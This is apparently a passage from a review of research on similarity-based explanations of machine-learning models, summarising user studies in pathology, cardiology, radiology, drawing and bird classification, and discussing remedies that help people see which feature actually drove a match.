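In the user study, 12 pathologists each diagnosed six prostate images on which other pathologists had disagreed. They used SMILY's refinement tools for three images and an ordinary ranked grid for the other three. On seven-point scales, they rated the examples they found with the tools as more useful (4.7 against 3.7) and the work as less effortful (2.8 against 3.3). They also rated the system as more capable (6.0 against 4.7), although the tools did not change the network. All 12 preferred SMILY. Diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions, but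 the study was too small to detect a subtle difference.

### Users' theories about the search

When a result surprised them, many of the pathologists looked for something in their own image that would explain it. One decided that the search "must have been picking up on some of these single nuclei". Another wanted to cut out a gland and search again to test a theory. Cai and colleagues had designed the tools to improve search results, but users also used them to find out how the search worked.

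Cropping out a gland is a manual perturbation test. It removes the gland's colour, outline and texture together, so it can suggest which part of the image influenced the result but can't identify the feature responsible.

The sliders are less suitable for such tests. Moving the fused-glands slider nearly always brings up more fused glands, whatever the original search depended on. Some users felt reassured when each refinement returned more images with the diagnosis they had in mind. Cai and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, since people may refine a search only toward what they already believe.

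Users sometimes noticed confounded features for themselves. One kept choosing examples to improve his results, then realised that they all contained a lot of stroma (supporting tissue), as his original image did. He switched to a slider and got better results. Other users couldn't tell whether an odd result was a mistake by the software or a sign of something they had missed.

Nobody knew which features had made the network place these tissue images close together, so Cai and colleagues couldn't check whether the users' theories were right. Their observations show that the question "similar in what respect?" comes up in expert work and that users supply their own answers, but not how often those answers are wrong.

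### Doctors reading similar heartbeats

Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, observed 11 physicians and three medical students using a network that classifies heartbeats. The display laid the traces of a heartbeat's nearest neighbours over one another. In one condition, participants could also edit the heartbeat, for instance by stretching it, and see how the neighbours changed.

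Ten of the 14 used clinical features they saw in the similar examples to explain the network's behaviour. One said that an elevation and a gap were "making it think ventricular", meaning a beat that starts in the heart's lower chambers. Another physician said that ventricular beats should have a broad spike, and saw one in all the similar examples. A third explained the same label by saying that the beat was narrow. The last two both found that the display fitted their explanation, though they may have had different widths in mind, and the network may not use the same feature for every beat.

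The physician who had mentioned narrowness predicted that stretching the beat would make its neighbours more normal. It did, and the physician became more confident in the network's label. But when other participants made edits they expected to produce an abnormal beat, the neighbours sometimes also became more normal, because the training data contained few examples of some abnormal classes. If many kinds of edit have this effect, the physician's result is only weak evidence that the network relied on narrowness.

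The neighbours did help participants question wrong outputs. Participants accepted 48 per cent of the network's incorrect labels when shown neighbours, compared with 73 per cent when shown highlighted segments of the trace.

### Examples in a drawing game

The drawing-game experiment that Jin and colleagues summarise was the largest of these studies, with 1,150 users. In the game, QuickDraw, people draw an object and software tries to recognise it. *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) compared two kinds of explanation. "Normative" explanations showed other people's drawings of the object the user was supposed to draw, while "comparative" explanations showed similar-looking drawings of other objects.

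Users who saw normative examples after the system failed to recognise their drawing had a better opinion of it. Comparative examples did not always improve users' opinions, possibly because they sometimes exposed the system's limitations and surprised people.

Comparative examples are closer to a similarity explanation because they show what the software treated as similar to the drawing. Normative examples show what a recognisable drawing looks like, which may make a failure seem reasonable without explaining it. Both results are about how people felt about the system, not which shared feature they inferred.

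In a small demonstration with the same collection of drawings, Suresh and colleagues erased the inner rings from a drawing of an onion, and nearly all its neighbours became blueberries. The rings had evidently mattered, but someone who saw only a row of ringed onions could just as well have thought the model matched them by their outline.

### What people say about similar examples

In the EUCA interviews about mock-up explanations, one participant likened similar examples to how people decide, by comparing a new picture with ones they know. This remark describes belief projection. Another said that reading about a similar person with diabetes made the system's prediction emotionally convincing. Jin and colleagues report that participants became confused when similar examples had different predictions. A nearest-neighbour search can easily return such examples.

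Participants also asked for help comparing cases. One didn't want to read whole patient records and suggested a table with the important features highlighted. Another thought that marking the similarities and differences between cases could help a doctor. Microsoft lists a related problem in its design guidance on explanation by example: the criteria for similarity may mean nothing to users.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, observed how people compare examples when nobody marks the features. They asked 26 people to think aloud while deciding either whether someone earned more than $50,000 or which of five professions an online biography described. Participants saw a model's prediction. For half the cases, they also saw the two nearest neighbours from the model's training data, each with the model's prediction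 and the correct answer.

Participants used the features they thought should matter to judge whether the neighbours were really similar. One accepted a neighbour because the two people had similar working hours and education. Another rejected one because the difference between an associate's and a bachelor's degree can matter at a certain age. With biographies, people reasoned from phrases, professional associations and writing style.

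The software had chosen the neighbours in a much simpler way. For income, it added up the squared differences between the entries in two profiles, so it could not account for a degree mattering more at one age than at another. For biographies, it compared words without regard to their order, so it could detect writing style only through word choice. A separate model made the predictions, and the neighbours did not show which features that model had relied on either.

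Even so, the neighbours improved people's decisions. On income, accuracy rose from 61.1 per cent without help from the AI to 71.1 per cent with predictions and neighbours. On biographies, it rose from 60.0 to 71.2 per cent. The model was right on 62.5 per cent of cases, so people using the neighbours did better than either people or the model alone.

Much of the improvement seems to have come from the answers shown with the neighbours. If the model had been wrong about both neighbours, participants had good reason to doubt its prediction for the new case, and they often did. In this small set of cases, whenever the model was wrong about both neighbours, its prediction was also wrong. Participants could use those errors to judge the prediction without knowing which features the software had compared.

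One person rejected the label "teacher" because the biography and its two neighbours mentioned "sophisticated" art venues. All three biographies were of professors, so the decision was correct, whether or not the venues had influenced the software's choice of neighbours. Participants who asked for improvements wanted the system to highlight similar and different features, show examples that varied in different features, and let them change a profile to see whether the prediction changed.

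### Similar-case search in radiology

More recent studies of similar-case search in hospitals mostly measure how well doctors diagnose. In *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions*, Rumberger, Lim and colleagues (2025) had 36 radiologists each diagnose eight MRI scans of the eye and its socket. For four of the scans, the radiologists could use a tool that ranks diseases by how similar their stored images are to the patient's. They diagnosed 73.6 per cent of cases correctly with the tool available and 63.2 per cent without it (p = 0.049).

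Accuracy on individual scans rose for 21 of the 48 and fell for nine. For three of those nine, it dropped from two thirds to zero, although only three radiologists read each scan in each condition. A misleading match is one possible cause of the drops, but the researchers did not measure what the radiologists thought the images had in common.

In *Mind the gap*, a review of image search in radiology, Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues (2026) point out, as SMILY's users had seven years earlier, that the kind of similarity that matters depends on the task. A radiologist may care about a lesion's form when making a diagnosis, its change in volume when monitoring treatment, and its location when working in an emergency department. Current systems combine all these features in one embedding.

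Spada and colleagues write in their review that no existing system lets clinicians choose the kind of similarity when they search. SMILY's sliders came close, but it was a research prototype for pathology. They also write that no commercial systems exist for clinical radiology, which is too strong, because researchers had tested one from Siemens Healthineers the year before.

### Whether expertise helps

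A test of a Siemens image retrieval tool offers some evidence that experts get more out of similar cases than trainees do. In Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues (2025), *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*, two trainee radiologists and one expert used the tool on scans of patients with suspected lung disease. The expert called it relevant to the diagnosis in 27 of 28 cases, while the trainees did so in 32 of the 61 cases in which they used it. Böttcher and colleagues had expected trainees to benefit most, and suggest that the trainees found the results harder to interpret.

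The expert may also have been inclined to rate results as relevant. The top result shared a visible pattern with the selected region in only 16 of the 24 scans that showed disease. Yet the expert must have called the tool relevant for at least seven of the other eight, and for at least three of the four scans without disease, which the software does not cover. Lower-ranked results or the accompanying medical text may have helped, and "relevant" could mean only that the tool had made the reader more confident.

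Rumberger and colleagues found no consistent pattern by rank. Senior radiologists were right in 40.7 per cent of cases when they used only ordinary references and 77.4 per cent when they used only the search tool. Trainees also improved, from 62.3 to 79.5 per cent, but board-certified radiologists below senior rank fell from 59.1 to 53.1 per cent. Only the change for senior radiologists was statistically significant. Rank was also a poor guide to relevant expertise, since 28 of the 36 participants had little or no experience with this kind of scan.

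Experts seem better equipped to test a theory. The medical students in Suresh and colleagues' study often didn't use the editor because they felt they "didn't know enough" to choose a change worth trying. Physicians could name a feature, predict the effect of changing it and test that prediction. A pathologist can also see that a search result "looks nothing like" the cancer in the query, which a lay person might miss.

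The same knowledge can give experts stronger expectations about what the network must have used. Physicians explained neighbours by the features they would look for in a heartbeat, and pathologists did much the same with a network that had never trained on tissue. When a network relies on something without medical meaning, such as staining or a scanner's settings, an expert may already have a convincing clinical explanation and no reason to look further. This is plausible but unproven, because none of these researchers compared experts' explanations with a feature the network was known to have used, or compared experts with novices on the same examples.

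Knowing how networks learn may help in a different way from knowing medicine. When the neighbours shown for a rare kind of heartbeat looked wrong, Suresh and colleagues' participants did not consider that the training data might contain too few such beats. They understood this once the researchers explained it after the session.

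## Tests of explanations designed to prevent misreading

Most users have no researcher to tell them why an example looks wrong, so designers have tried to build that kind of help into the explanation or the model.

The red-footed prototype can show what each remedy adds. Suppose the classifier compares this stored picture of red, webbed feet with four new photographs. The scores below are invented.

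| Feet in the new photograph | Similarity score (invented) |
|---|---|
| Red and webbed | 5.0 |
| Red, not webbed | 4.6 |
| Grey and webbed | 1.2 |
| Grey, not webbed | 1.0 |

The score depends almost entirely on colour. The volunteer at the nature reserve sees only the photograph that scored 5.0, next to the stored picture, and believes the webbing produced the match.

### Several patches for each prototype

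A viewer who sees several patches for one prototype can rule out any feature that varies between them. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, built prototype networks that make this possible. Their method, ProtoConcepts, replaces the single point that represents a prototype in the embedding space with a ball. If d is the squared distance from a new patch to the centre of the ball, and r sets the size of the ball, the similarity score is the smaller of two numbers:

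score = min[log((d + 1)/(d + ε)), log((r + 1)/(r + ε))]

Every patch inside the ball gets the same score, because the second number is the smaller one whenever d is less than r. The display can therefore show any training patch inside the ball as an equally good picture of the prototype.

The three birds from the earlier two-feature example show why this could help. Bird A matched the query only in colour, bird B only in shape, and bird C nearly matched in both. If the model gives colour a weight of 0.9, a ball around the query with r = 0.07 contains A and C, which have similar colours and very different shapes. If shape has that weight, the ball contains B and C. The nearest neighbour was the same bird in both versions, but the contents of the ball differ.

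In one test with small balls, only about 61 of 202 prototypes contained any training patches, and accuracy fell from 85.4 to 81.5 per cent after the software removed the empty prototypes. A very large ball, however, may hold patches with little in common. With balls of a suitable size, the networks were about as accurate as the originals.

Ma and colleagues give the example of ruby-throated hummingbirds, whose males have a red throat. To explain its label for a male, ProtoPNet showed a stored patch with a red throat, so a viewer would probably think that red mattered. The ProtoConcepts version showed several patches, some with red throats and some with grey, which suggested that the prototype represented the grey head and the transition to a white breast. But these patches came from a separately trained network, so they don't show that ProtoPNet ignored the red.

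Extra patches would help the volunteer only if one of them showed a red foot without webbing. Such a patch scores 4.6, so it could lie inside the ball. But each prototype in the ProtoPNet version belongs to one species, and if every bird of that species has red, webbed feet, every patch will show both features. A patch with only the red is more likely in the ProtoPool version, where species share prototypes.

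The user test covered ten photographs. For each one, online participants saw the best-matching prototypes for the two species the network rated most probable, and chose the species they thought it had predicted. About 50 people answered each survey. Those who saw several patches per prototype were right 62.1 per cent of the time, compared with 51.5 per cent for those who saw single patches (p = 0.003), or roughly one more correct answer in ten. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

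Participants did not have to say what the patches had in common. Extra patches also show more of what a species looks like, so people may have chosen better by comparing the birds' general appearance. That would fit Yang and colleagues' finding that examples helped most when the categories were unfamiliar.

### Naming the feature

A perturbation test would give the volunteer a more direct answer. In the invented case, turning the feet grey lowers the score by 3.8, and removing the webbing lowers it by 0.4. The display could print these numbers beside the pictures, or just the words "foot colour".

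Ma and colleagues object that such labels are incomplete. A viewer who learns that texture is important to a prototype still doesn't know what kind of texture. Similarly, a viewer who reads "foot colour" can't tell whether the classifier responds only to red or also to orange. Examples could fill this gap. The label would direct attention to colour, and a row of matching feet in several shades would show which colours count.

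Some features are hard to describe and have no established name. Ma and colleagues mention mammography, where a network might compare patches of one such type of breast tissue. A language model could write a description, but the description could easily fit the examples and still be wrong, as has happened with labels for network units.

Highlighting a region gives the viewer less information than naming a feature. In one condition of the heartbeat study, Suresh and colleagues marked the important segments of the trace. A medical student asked whether the network was using the height or the width of a marked segment, and why it was using only that part.

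People seem to like explanations that name a feature. In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, Aryal and Keane (2026) studied "even if" explanations of loan decisions. An example of the plain version is that the bank would have approved a customer's loan even if they had asked for $65,000. The longer version adds the reason, which is that they have a fair credit score. To find the reason, the software raises the loan amount in steps and tracks how much each feature contributes to the decision. It names the feature whose contribution grows most steadily while the loan amount's contribution shrinks.

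Fifteen people compared the two versions in 32 cases. They found the longer one more useful in 69 per cent of the cases where the loan was approved and 80 per cent of those where it was rejected. The equivalent explanation for the volunteer would be "This bird would match even if its feet were not webbed, because they are red." That would correct her mistake, but the study measured only which version people preferred. Participants had no way to check the reason, so they might have liked a wrong one just as much.

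### Analogous pairs and highlighted words

*Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners* (Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2022) compared highlighted features with examples in the same user study. Both explained a model that calculates a distance between two sentences, with a small distance meaning that they are similar.

To decide which words to highlight, the software alters the sentences slightly, records how the model's distance changes, and fits a simpler formula to the results:

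distance ≈ Σ (xⱼ − yⱼ) Aⱼₖ (xₖ − yₖ), summed over all pairs of words j and k

xⱼ is 1 if the first sentence contains word j and 0 if it doesn't, and yⱼ is defined the same way for the second sentence. Aⱼₖ is the joint effect of words j and k on the distance. The model placed "A man is playing a harp" and "A man is playing a keyboard" 0.38 apart. Only two words differ, so the formula reduces to the effect of "harp", plus the effect of "keyboard", minus twice their joint effect. With invented values of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.16, this gives 0.70 − 0.32 = 0.38. The subtraction reflects that replacing one instrument with another changes the meaning less than swapping two unrelated words would.

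The other explanation was a set of analogies, which are pairs of sentences related in much the same way as the original pair. The software searches for pairs that the model places about as far apart as the original two sentences. It favours pairs with a similar kind of change from one sentence to the other, and it also favours variety among the chosen pairs.

The variety among the pairs is supposed to expose confounded features. Suppose a model treats two patients as similar, and they share both a disease and a social background. If the other pairs also share a disease but come from varied backgrounds, the user can rule out background as the reason.

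However, the method may not produce this kind of variety, because it uses the model's own distance to measure how much the pairs differ. If the model ignores social background, two pairs that differ only in background count as identical, so including both adds no measured variety. Such pairs would then appear together only by chance. A measure of variety that doesn't depend on the model would suit the purpose better.

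Analogies also leave the reader to work out the shared relation. For the sentences about the harp and the keyboard, the best analogy paired a sentence about someone playing hackysack with one about a man playing a keyboard, at a distance of 0.40. Ramamurthy and colleagues take this as a sign that the action influences the model more than the object does. A reader could equally conclude that the model responds to sentence form, since all four sentences share the same form.

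In the user study, 41 people predicted whether the model had rated two sentences similar, somewhat similar or dissimilar. Most had a background in data science, engineering or business analytics. Participants were significantly more accurate with either analogies or highlighted words than with three simpler explanations, one of which was a version of the highlighting that ignored substitutions. Analogies did slightly better than highlighted words, but the difference was not significant.

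In their comments, some participants said they trusted the examples more than the words, while others preferred the words because they were brief and precise. A couple suggested showing both so that users could check one against the other.

Both displays revealed part of the answer. Participants saw the model's scores for the analogous pairs, and the software had chosen those pairs because their scores were close to the one participants had to predict. People who saw highlighted words also saw an estimate of the score they had to predict. Ramamurthy and colleagues report evidence that participants used their own judgement with the analogies, but people could answer correctly without working out what the sentences shared. One participant noticed that all three analogies sometimes fell into the same category, and thought this might be useful. The study did not test whether varied analogies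 worked better than similar ones.

### Near misses and edited inputs

Analogies show the viewer other pairs with about the same score. The volunteer would also benefit from seeing a near miss, a bird that resembles the stored picture in the feature she has in mind but gets a low score. The photograph of grey, webbed feet scores 1.2, which shows that webbing is not enough for a match. The photograph of red feet without webbing scores 4.6, so the classifier does not need both features.

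Earlier research on reasoning from past cases supports using near misses. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) summarise this research as finding that examples near the boundary between two classes are often more informative to people than the examples closest to the query.

Microsoft suggests that designers decide which dimension of similarity to illustrate, and include varied examples that illustrate several dimensions. This works if the designer knows which dimensions the model used. Otherwise, a display that matches one bird by colour and another by webbing may persuade viewers that the model uses both.

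Suitable photographs may also be hard to find. A real bird with grey, webbed feet probably belongs to another species and differs in its beak, plumage and surroundings too. Editing the original photograph avoids this problem because the rest of the picture stays the same.

Suresh and colleagues built such an editor for heartbeats that offers a small set of changes they had worked out with a cardiologist. A doctor can stretch, compress, amplify or dampen the whole beat or any segment. The software runs the edited beat through the network, finds its 50 nearest neighbours and draws lines to show which were also neighbours of the original.

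These edits correspond to features that doctors already use, but each edit changes several at once. Stretching a beat widens its spike and makes its slopes gentler. A doctor who stretches a beat and sees its neighbours change may attribute the change to the width when the network used the slope.

Participants were no more likely to question wrong labels with the editor. They accepted 50 per cent of them, compared with 48 per cent with neighbours alone. Each of the 14 participants saw only four wrong labels in each condition, so the difference is about one answer. Some participants found the range of possible edits too open-ended. Suresh and colleagues suggest that software could propose a few edits that change the output, as a starting point for users' own tests. Sixt and colleagues' counterfactual images were similar, and more people recognised that colour mattered when shown these images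 than when shown the grid.

An editor could also reinforce the volunteer's mistake. If she removes only the webbing, the score falls from 5.0 to 4.6. Because she expected a fall, she may feel that she was right. She would see how small the fall was only if she also changed the colour, which lowers the score to 1.2. An editor that automatically tested a few other features and listed the results would give her this comparison.

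### Splitting a prototype in two

Other designers have changed the model so that its prototypes are easier to interpret. YoursProtoP, the model in *Personalized Interpretability*, splits mixed prototypes in two. Users assign each of a prototype's patches to concept A, concept B or "something else". The software then copies the part of the network that detects the prototype, and trains the original to respond to A and the copy to B.

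In a user study, 54 people worked with pictures of birds, cars or pets, 18 people for each. They looked at the ten prototypes that an automatic measure had rated most inconsistent, and split those they also found inconsistent.

| | Birds | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes that users found inconsistent | 91.7% | 86.1% | 70.6% |
| Split prototypes that users found more consistent | 88.3% | 84.2% | 80.4% |
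| Agreement between users on the concepts | 89% | 87% | 50% |

Users had just sorted the patches themselves, so they had reason to expect an improvement. No comparison group rated prototypes that the software had split at random. The low agreement for pets may mean that these prototypes mixed more than two concepts, which the method can handle only by repeated splitting. Splitting many prototypes may also cause problems, since in a test with computer-generated birds the model became less accurate as the number of splits increased.

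A consistent prototype can still be confounded. Splitting one computer-generated prototype produced a prototype for legs and another for a red wing together with a leg. Someone looking at patches from the second still can't tell which of the two features matters.

Splitting also creates the misreading problem in reverse, because the software has to infer which difference the user meant from a few sorted patches, and these may differ in more ways than the user noticed. If the volunteer put webbed feet in A and unwebbed feet in B, and most of the webbed feet were in water, the new prototypes might detect water rather than webbing.

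### Finding the part in a new image

*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) separates what a part is from how it looks. The system describes each image with at most 16 of its 1,024 part concepts, such as a wheel or a dog's nose. It assigns every location in the image to exactly one concept, so the concepts' regions cannot overlap. It then calculates how each region differs from the typical example of its concept and stores the result as a code called an attribute.

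For the volunteer's bird, one concept might cover the feet, and the attribute might group them with similar-looking feet. If those other feet were all red but only some were webbed, she could work out that the attribute represents colour. But she would still have to infer this from examples, because the attribute is a code with no name.

The researchers asked 120 people to rate how consistently a concept captured the same part, and to choose which of four regions in a new image matched the concept. Participants chose the right region 69 per cent of the time with DisParQ, 60 per cent with PIP-Net and 53 per cent with a system that takes its concepts from language. Guessing would give 25 per cent. They also rated DisParQ's concepts the most consistent.

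Both tasks were about the part, not its attribute, but the model's output depends heavily on attributes, and accuracy fell by 12.2 percentage points without them. A person who thinks the model matched webbing and one who thinks it matched redness would both point to the feet. Someone who correctly identifies the feet as the matching part may therefore still not know what separates one species from another.

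Pardyl and colleagues can also measure how much a prediction depends on a part by deleting that part from the description and recalculating the output. Deleting the feet removes their colour and shape together. Pardyl and colleagues warn that even concepts that look coherent may encode accidental correlations in the training data.

### Choosing more typical neighbours

Ford and Keane changed how the software chooses examples without changing the classifier. They used handwritten digits in Kannada, a script from southern India that their participants were unlikely to know. The ordinary nearest neighbours of a badly written digit may also be badly written, and someone who cannot read the script has trouble telling whether those neighbours show the right digit.

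For each digit, the software builds a standard image by taking the median value of every pixel across the training examples. It also finds the regions that most affect the classifier's output, and stores them as masks. It then compares each training example with the standard image:

loss = sum of the squared pixel differences inside all the masks

The viewer sees the three examples with the lowest loss. They are closer to the standard image than ordinary neighbours are, but further from the digit the viewer has to check.

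Each of the 98 participants judged 36 labels, half of them wrong. People who saw the typical examples judged correctly 70 per cent of the time and took 12.9 seconds per image, compared with 65 per cent and 15.7 seconds for those who saw ordinary neighbours. The benefit came from the wrong labels, which the first group was more willing to doubt. Both groups were equally confident about the correct labels. The typical examples did not change people's trust in the system or how helpful they found the explanations, so asking only for opinions would have missed the improvement.

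The examples show what the digit should look like more than they explain a similarity. In the formula, the digit being explained affects which examples are chosen only through its predicted label. Participants did not see the masks either, so the display did not directly show them which strokes the classifier had used. With examples chosen this way, the volunteer would see three typical members of the species, all with red, webbed feet. These could help her notice that the species name was wrong, but not that colour had produced the match.

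The digits were clean, centred images. The method would need changes to work on bird photographs, because the birds are in different positions and a median of thousands of photographs would be a blur.

### Warning the viewer

The remedies so far add to or change what the viewer sees. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) tried telling people what an explanation cannot show.

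Nine people were first interviewed about a system that scores applications for a higher credit limit. They saw scores for the importance of each feature, changes that would have raised the applicant's score, and curves showing how the score would change if one feature varied. None of these explanations used similar examples. Participants understood what each explanation showed directly, but they seldom realised when it could not answer a question that went further. For instance, all nine tried to rank the features using the curves, although a curve's steepness does not measure how much the feature contributed to the current score.

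Seeing all the explanations together did not reliably correct these mistakes. One participant had ranked the features by their curves, then took the importance scores as confirmation that this method was valid. Another ignored an explanation that made no sense to them and kept using the curves. This is a concern for displays that add importance scores to similar examples, because a viewer who has already decided that the model used webbing may try to fit the scores to that idea.

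The Explanation Navigator is a chatbot that checks each question against a written record of what the current explanation can and cannot show. If the question goes beyond the explanation, the chatbot says why and then gives a different explanation that answers it.

Xuan and colleagues tested the chatbot online with 316 people. Some saw explanations that used importance scores, and the others saw curves. One group had only the explanation. Another could also question a version of the chatbot that explained the limits but offered no other explanation, and the rest could question the full version. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot. For six of these, the correct answer was that participants could not tell from the explanation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to those six.

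| | Importance scores | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation alone | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| With its limits explained | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| With its limits explained and another explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People who used the full version of the chatbot also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer, which suggests that it did more than teach them to answer "cannot tell" more often. With importance scores, for example, their accuracy on these questions rose from 67.6 to 80.4 per cent. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study and the other group spent about ten. The online study also had no group that received another explanation without hearing about the limits of the original one. The view that another explanation alone would not be enough is based on the nine interviews.

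For the red-footed prototype, the chatbot would tell the volunteer that the display shows which stored patch was close to her bird, but not which feature made it close. It would then give her the perturbation test results, 3.8 for colour and 0.4 for webbing. If people treat similar examples as they treated the curves, this should work better than printing the numbers without comment.

The chatbot responds only to questions, however, and the volunteer may not have any because she thinks she already knows why the bird matched. Participants in the online study had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants, which gave the chatbot many chances to correct them. A fixed sentence under every similarity explanation would reach people who never ask, but they might soon stop reading it.

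### What the tests measured

The tests used different tasks, so their results cannot rank the remedies.

| Remedy | Participants | Task | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several patches per prototype | About 50 per survey | Choose which of two species the model predicted | Prediction |
| Analogies or highlighted words | 41 | Predict how similar the model found two sentences | Prediction |
| "Even if" explanation with a named feature | 15 | Choose the more useful explanation | Preference |
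| Neighbours with an input editor | 14 | Decide on a diagnosis with the model's help | Reliance on the output |
| Split prototypes | 54 | Say whether the new prototypes are more consistent | Perceived consistency |
| Part concepts | 120 | Rate consistency and find the part in a new image | Perceived consistency and location |
| More typical neighbours | 98 | Judge whether the model's label is correct | Judgement of the output |
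| Explanation Navigator | 316 | Answer questions, or say that the explanation cannot answer them | Understanding of the explanation's limits |

None of these tasks required participants to name the feature behind a match, and the volunteer could do well on most of them while still believing that feature was webbing. She would predict the right species whenever the alternative had neither red nor webbed feet. She would also find the feet in a new photograph and judge a row of red, webbed feet to be consistent.

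The Explanation Navigator's test comes closest to detecting her error. If she answered that she could not tell from the display whether webbing mattered, she would have recognised that her belief lacked support. She could still give that answer without knowing that the classifier used colour.

Researchers could test for the named feature with a model trained on invented animals, as Sixt and colleagues did, or on photographs with an added signal. Each group of participants would see one of the displays and say in their own words what the examples shared. They would then predict the model's output for images where the likely answers lead to different predictions. In the invented case, someone who had understood the classifier would expect the red foot without webbing to match and the grey, webbed foot not to, while someone who thought the classifier used webbing would expect the opposite.
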